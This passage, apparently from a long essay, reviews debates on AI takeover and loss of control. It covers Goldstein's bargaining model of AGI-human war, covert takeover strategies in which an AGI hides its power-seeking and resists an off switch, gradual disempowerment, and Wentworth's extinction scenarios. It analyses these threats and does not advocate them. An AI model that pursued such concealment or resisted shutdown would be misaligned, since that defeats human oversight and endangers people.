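The commenters who thought war wasteful were making a point close to a standard idea in political science, that two sides can usually both do better by settling than by fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein applies this idea to AGIs that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with people's. He excludes dramatically stronger AIs, because they would no more bargain with people than people bargain with the ants they step on. His model therefore fits Wentworth's scenario of a moderately superhuman AGI better than the one Wentworth expects, in which humanity loses overnight.

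In the model, the AGI and humanity divide a pot of resources worth 1. War destroys a share $d$ of it and the winner takes the rest. If the AGI's chance of winning is $p$, war is worth $p(1-d)$ to the AGI and $(1-p)(1-d)$ to humanity. Those amounts add up to $1-d$, so the two sides have an extra $d$ to share if they avoid war.

Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the AGI has a 40 percent chance of winning and war would destroy a quarter of the pot. War is then worth 0.30 of the original pot to the AGI and 0.45 to humanity. Both sides prefer any deal that gives the AGI between 0.30 and 0.55.

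Hidden information can make a deal impossible. Suppose the AGI has found a weakness in human defences that raises its chance of winning to 80 percent, while people still believe the chance is 40 percent. The AGI now expects 0.60 from war, but people won't offer more than 0.55. If it explained the weakness, they could repair it, and if it only said it had found one, they might suspect a bluff. In general, no deal is possible once the AGI's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds humanity's estimate of that chance by more than $d/(1-d)$, which is one third here. Goldstein expects large disagreements of this kind because scores on AI tests don't translate into odds of winning a war, there are no past wars with AIs to learn from, and some people may refuse to believe that an AI could win at all.

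A deal can also fail when both sides agree about the odds but can't enforce promises. Suppose there is a new pot worth 1 every year for ten years. The winner of a war keeps every pot from then on, but war damage shrinks each one by a quarter. Both sides know that the AGI's chance of winning will rise from 40 to 90 percent after the first year. Fighting immediately is worth 3 to the AGI and 4.5 to humanity over the decade, so both would prefer an even split, which gives them 5 each. But from the second year on, the AGI could expect $0.9 \times 0.75 = 0.675$ a year from war and would no longer accept 0.5. Humanity could then keep at most 0.325 a year. Even if the AGI gave humanity the whole pot in the first year, humanity would get $1 + 9 \times 0.325 = 3.925$ in total, less than the 4.5 it could expect from attacking immediately.

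Goldstein's example of such a preventive attack is Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. He thinks the problem could be worse with AI, because new abilities can appear suddenly and AI systems may improve themselves.

Readers of the forum introduction to Goldstein's paper questioned whether the model fits. One doubted that either humanity or AI would act as a single party. Goldstein answered that one AI, or several acting together, would only need enough power to compete with states. Another reader compared AI doom to a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. An AI like that wouldn't bargain, but it also wouldn't recruit allies or stage a fake rivalry.

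The model also leaves out the case that commenters on Wentworth's post had in mind, in which an AGI tries to take everything before people know there is a dispute. Suppose the attempt succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise leads to the same war. With the original numbers, the AGI can expect $s + 0.30(1-s)$, which is better than 0.55, the most that people would offer, whenever $s$ is above about 0.36. So it could prefer a secret attempt even if it thought that people would probably catch it. If people could reliably switch it off when they caught it, failure would be worth nothing and $s$ would have to be above 0.55. A weaker AI might also overestimate $s$ and act too soon, as the hopeful commenter imagined.

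Goldstein thinks a compromise over such a switch would be unusually hard to reach, because an AGI that accepted the switch would give up power, including power in later disputes. Installing the switch would probably be easier before any AI was strong enough to bargain over it.

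## Whether people could lose control gradually

An off switch helps only if somebody wants to use it, and few people would shut down a company for doing well. One commenter on Wentworth's post, apparently the user Dagon, thought a company would most likely be the visible participant in the conflict, which would look like people with AI help opposing other people's laws and customs.

In the commenter's scenario, a company's AI becomes so good at gaining resources that outsiders see only a powerful company whose aims have little to do with what its customers want. It lobbies and advertises so well that it gains power when groups of people try to fight it. The AI doesn't care about status, so it has no reason to reveal that it is in charge. The commenter thought it almost certain that many people would cooperate, knowingly or not, because they expected to benefit or even believed that everyone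 would benefit.

The commenter added that this might already be happening, since a determined AI is hard to tell apart from a successful corporation, which is arguably an agent separate from the people in it. Someone replied with a link to a 2010 essay in which the novelist Charles Stross compares corporations to alien invaders. But a corporation still works through people, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a newspaper. A company that lets software make its decisions has fewer people who could do any of this.

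Another reply came from a reader who had recently led machine-learning work at a "data driven company". The firm had tried to replace human decisions with models at every level, because the models made more money, more reliably and with fewer hours of human work. Over several years it cut the number of human decision makers, and each cut raised profits. It was soon spending more on data, testing and maintenance for the models than on wages. This is one person's account of one unnamed firm. Its managers could presumably have reversed any of these changes, but at each step they had to consider only whether the next model would be profitable, so they never had to decide whether people should stay in charge.

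### No obvious moment to resist

Thane Ruthenis's December 2023 post "Humanity vs AGI Will Never Look Like Humanity vs AGI to Humanity" takes up a similar theme. It describes a covert takeover planned by an AGI, but the reasons people fail to resist would also apply to an unplanned decline in human control.

Ruthenis argues that real threats rarely look as clear as in films. A whiff of smoke might be a fire or a neighbour's bad cooking, and people hesitate to call for help because they fear looking foolish. An AGI could maintain that doubt by having a respectable reason for each gain in power and by staying useful to somebody, so that shutting it down would always do visible harm. People who were 90 percent sure of the danger might still not act together, because collective action needs closer to 99 percent.

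People might never reach a point where shutting down the AI seems worthwhile. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a takeover would do 100 units of harm. In the first year, people think there is a 3 percent chance that one is under way, and a shutdown would do 5 units of harm. The expected harm from doing nothing is 3 units, so they wait. By the fifth year the chance has risen to 30 percent, but hospitals and banks now rely on the AI, and a shutdown would do 40 units of harm. Waiting still looks less harmful. Someone who put the harm of a takeover at 1,000 units would have acted in the first year, but everyone else would have thought they were wildly overreacting.

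Ruthenis also doubts that humanity would resist as a group. If the AGI became a party-political issue, about half of American politicians would side with it. If that failed, it could offer its help to dictators. It could also out-lobby its opponents and use better lawyers to fight their lawsuits. Ruthenis thinks the point of no return comes when the AGI's efforts start to succeed slightly more often than its opponents' do, which could be long before anyone dies.

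One reader asked why a powerful AGI would put time and effort into hiding a conflict when it could win faster by poisoning the air or stealing an army of drones. That is a good objection if the AGI is strong enough to win at once, as Wentworth expects. A weaker AGI would be in more danger if people noticed it. Another reader expected many warnings, because GPT-4 alone had frightened many people and safety incidents would frighten more, perhaps enough for politicians to cripple the industry. OpenAI's 2026 incidents were warnings of a sort, but they didn't test whether people would resist an AI that was seeking power.

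### Why not train an AI that takes no cut?

Matthew Barnett, the reader who imagined people becoming obsolete without any coup, argued about it at length with another reader under Ruthenis's post. Barnett expects human influence to shrink slowly and mostly in the open. AIs would change society for ordinary motives, much as young people change it in ways that old people dislike. Most people would put up with this because they would also benefit from AI.

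Barnett's opponent asked why people wouldn't train competing AIs that didn't take a share if the existing ones were plainly gathering money and power. Barnett answered that people would try, but would lose patience and settle for AIs that were slightly power-seeking. Later, once AIs were legal persons, replacing one would violate its rights, and a new competitor could only drive down its pay. The opponent thought pay would fall a long way, because copying an AI is cheap and competition should push its wages towards the cost of the computers it runs on. An AI could hardly grow rich on that. The opponent also doubted that people would ever sign away most of the world's resources, and thought they were more likely to give well-behaved AIs, collectively, 2 to 10 percent of the company that made them.

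Barnett largely accepted the point about wages, but replied that the cheaper AIs wouldn't share human values perfectly either, so the world would still drift away from them, only more slowly. His opponent expected the loss to be more like a one-time, partial one.

Suppose people's share of influence falls by 2 percent a year. After $t$ years they have $0.98^t$ of it left, which is about 90 percent after five years, half after 34 and a tenth after 114. Suppose instead that AIs take 10 percent over the first five years and nothing more, so people permanently keep 90 percent. Human influence measured in the fifth year would be about the same in both cases, so a small early loss is weak evidence about whether the decline will continue.

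The difference depends on whether people can keep correcting their AIs. The opponent thought they could, because mostly aligned AIs would help align the next ones. Barnett thought AIs that waited for human approval would lose out to more independent ones. Barnett's view requires the drift to continue in the same direction for decades while people watch it happen, and he gave no strong reason why they would never stop it. But his opponent's answer assumes that the AIs doing the correcting are aligned. Another reader hoped that loyal but weaker AIs could hold off disloyal ones if they had far more resources. Someone replied that the strongest AIs would probably all be copies or variants of one system, and so would be misaligned together.

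### When institutions no longer need people

Barnett's story relies on AIs whose values differ slightly from people's. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if every AI did what its owner wanted.

Their argument starts from why institutions serve people. One reason is that people vote, choose what to buy and go on strike. Another is that institutions can't run without people. A government needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its policies and soldiers to obey its orders, so it has its own reasons to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content. Companies need staff and customers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, those reasons weaken, and a firm or state that keeps employing people anyway may lose to one that doesn't.

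People could lose much of the leverage that strikes give them. A general strike stops nearly everything in a country where people do 90 percent of the work, so the government has to negotiate. If machines did 95 percent, the strike would stop only 5 percent of the work. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, writes that the system must keep people around to do the work for now, but later it won't need to. One loss of control could also lead to another. A government that needed its citizens less might use AI to shape what they believe, which would make it harder for them to organise. Mowshowitz adds that "gradual" only means gradual compared with a sudden takeover.

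People have protections besides their economic value, though. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Governments have also banned practices that competition rewarded, such as child labour. These examples are only partly reassuring, since pensioners have working relatives who expect to retire one day, and the campaigners against child labour lived in countries that depended on workers. Still, they show that people don't automatically lose political power when they lose economic value.

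The owners of AIs could presumably also order them to protect human interests. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, discussed this case in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. Even if AIs were aligned to particular people or groups, he said, civilisation as a whole might head for outcomes nobody wanted, probably something like growth for its own sake. Each owner might prefer a slower race but be unable to leave it unilaterally. The argument therefore depends on a long failure to agree on rules, which is plausible between rival states but less so within a single country.

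### Would it be so bad?

The strongest objection to the paper may be one that accepts its forecast. When Kulveit announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good, judged impartially. He had made this argument in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, using the aristocracy as his main example. Aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution, and some suffered violence, but most of the new wealth did not come at their expense, and many of them lived as well as before or better. Humanity's share of power could likewise become very small without making individual people worse off.

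This is a serious challenge, because a smaller share of a much larger economy can still be large. But aristocrats owned land that the new economy needed, and the people who overtook them needed the same air and food, which AIs need not. A commenter under Ruthenis's post quoted the researcher Andrew Critch's worry that machines might gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which they could do without. Working horses are a grimmer precedent than aristocrats. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915, but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and cars had taken over their work. Unlike horses, people own property and write laws, so they start from a much better position, provided that those laws continue to bind whoever holds power.

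*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives some support to Barnett's side. It proposes that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI, much as an airline passenger can choose a destination without being able to fly. It also describes three forms of disempowerment that Bales distinguished in 2024. AIs might dominate people, take away their power to get what they want, or play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Bales calls the last of these disenfranchisement, and it is the only one that Barnett's peaceful decline would involve. Kulveit and colleagues expect further harm, because they think human flourishing needs resources that people without influence could no longer secure.

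### Signs of it in 2026

Another critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war, a financial crash or a strict law could interrupt it, which would give people time to take back some decisions.

There is plenty of evidence that people gladly hand work over to AI. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #153* quotes the pseudonymous OpenAI employee roon, who no longer writes any code and resents that computers didn't always work this way. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he had always loved programming and loved the new way even more. Both still choose what the software should do, so neither has lost control in Kulveit's sense, but they resemble the managers at the data-driven company, for whom each step was an improvement.

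Handing over judgment is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) examines an AI that can only give advice. The AI gains influence as its user stops checking its advice, and its answers affect how quickly that happens. A safety check before release might correctly show that no single answer could do much harm, yet miss the influence that builds up over months of use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found almost no effect from covert persuasion, but they measured political attitudes, and people may stop checking advice about their work or health without changing their politics.

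The best data on this come from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), who studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for exchanges that could leave users with a distorted view of reality, or lead them to judge or act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but the problem had become more common over time, and users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm. A company that trained its AI on those ratings could make the problem worse without intending to. The study didn't measure whether governments or employers need people any less, so it provides little evidence about the larger mechanism. Duvenaud mentions a planned index of how much agency people are losing, but describes this whole line of research as in its "beta" stage.

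### Wentworth's other ways to die

Wentworth later wrote about disasters with no hostile planner. In a January 2025 LessWrong comment, he complained that alignment researchers focused almost entirely on AIs that scheme against people. He considered scheming only a very small part of the ways AI could cause extinction, and listed others off the cuff.

In one of Wentworth's scenarios, an AI built for science and engineering can barely think about people. It works out that oxygen in the air hinders manufacturing and starts removing it. Its operators can't follow most of its plans, so they approve this one, and nobody discovers why the oxygen is disappearing until it is too late. In another scenario, AGIs behave like a colonising civilisation. Many people trade with them or ally with them against other people, and the AGIs keep their agreements, but humanity gradually loses control and eventually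 dies out.

The colonising AGIs resemble the commenter's company from 2022, with its willing human helpers. The oxygen story is harder to believe. Burning fossil fuels at the current rate would take roughly 30,000 years to use up the oxygen in the air. To remove it within a decade, an AI would need an industry thousands of times larger, which people would surely notice. Smaller versions, such as a chemical by-product that nobody has thought to measure, are easier to imagine.

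The AI in the oxygen story isn't fighting anyone, unlike the AGI in the 2022 post, but people are just as baffled because they don't understand the technology. Such confusion doesn't require an enemy, since the medieval lord could also have died in an accident at the dung heap. Wentworth still held his original expectation, though. His 2025 list also includes an AI that somebody leaves running overnight and that improves itself so fast that the world ends before morning.
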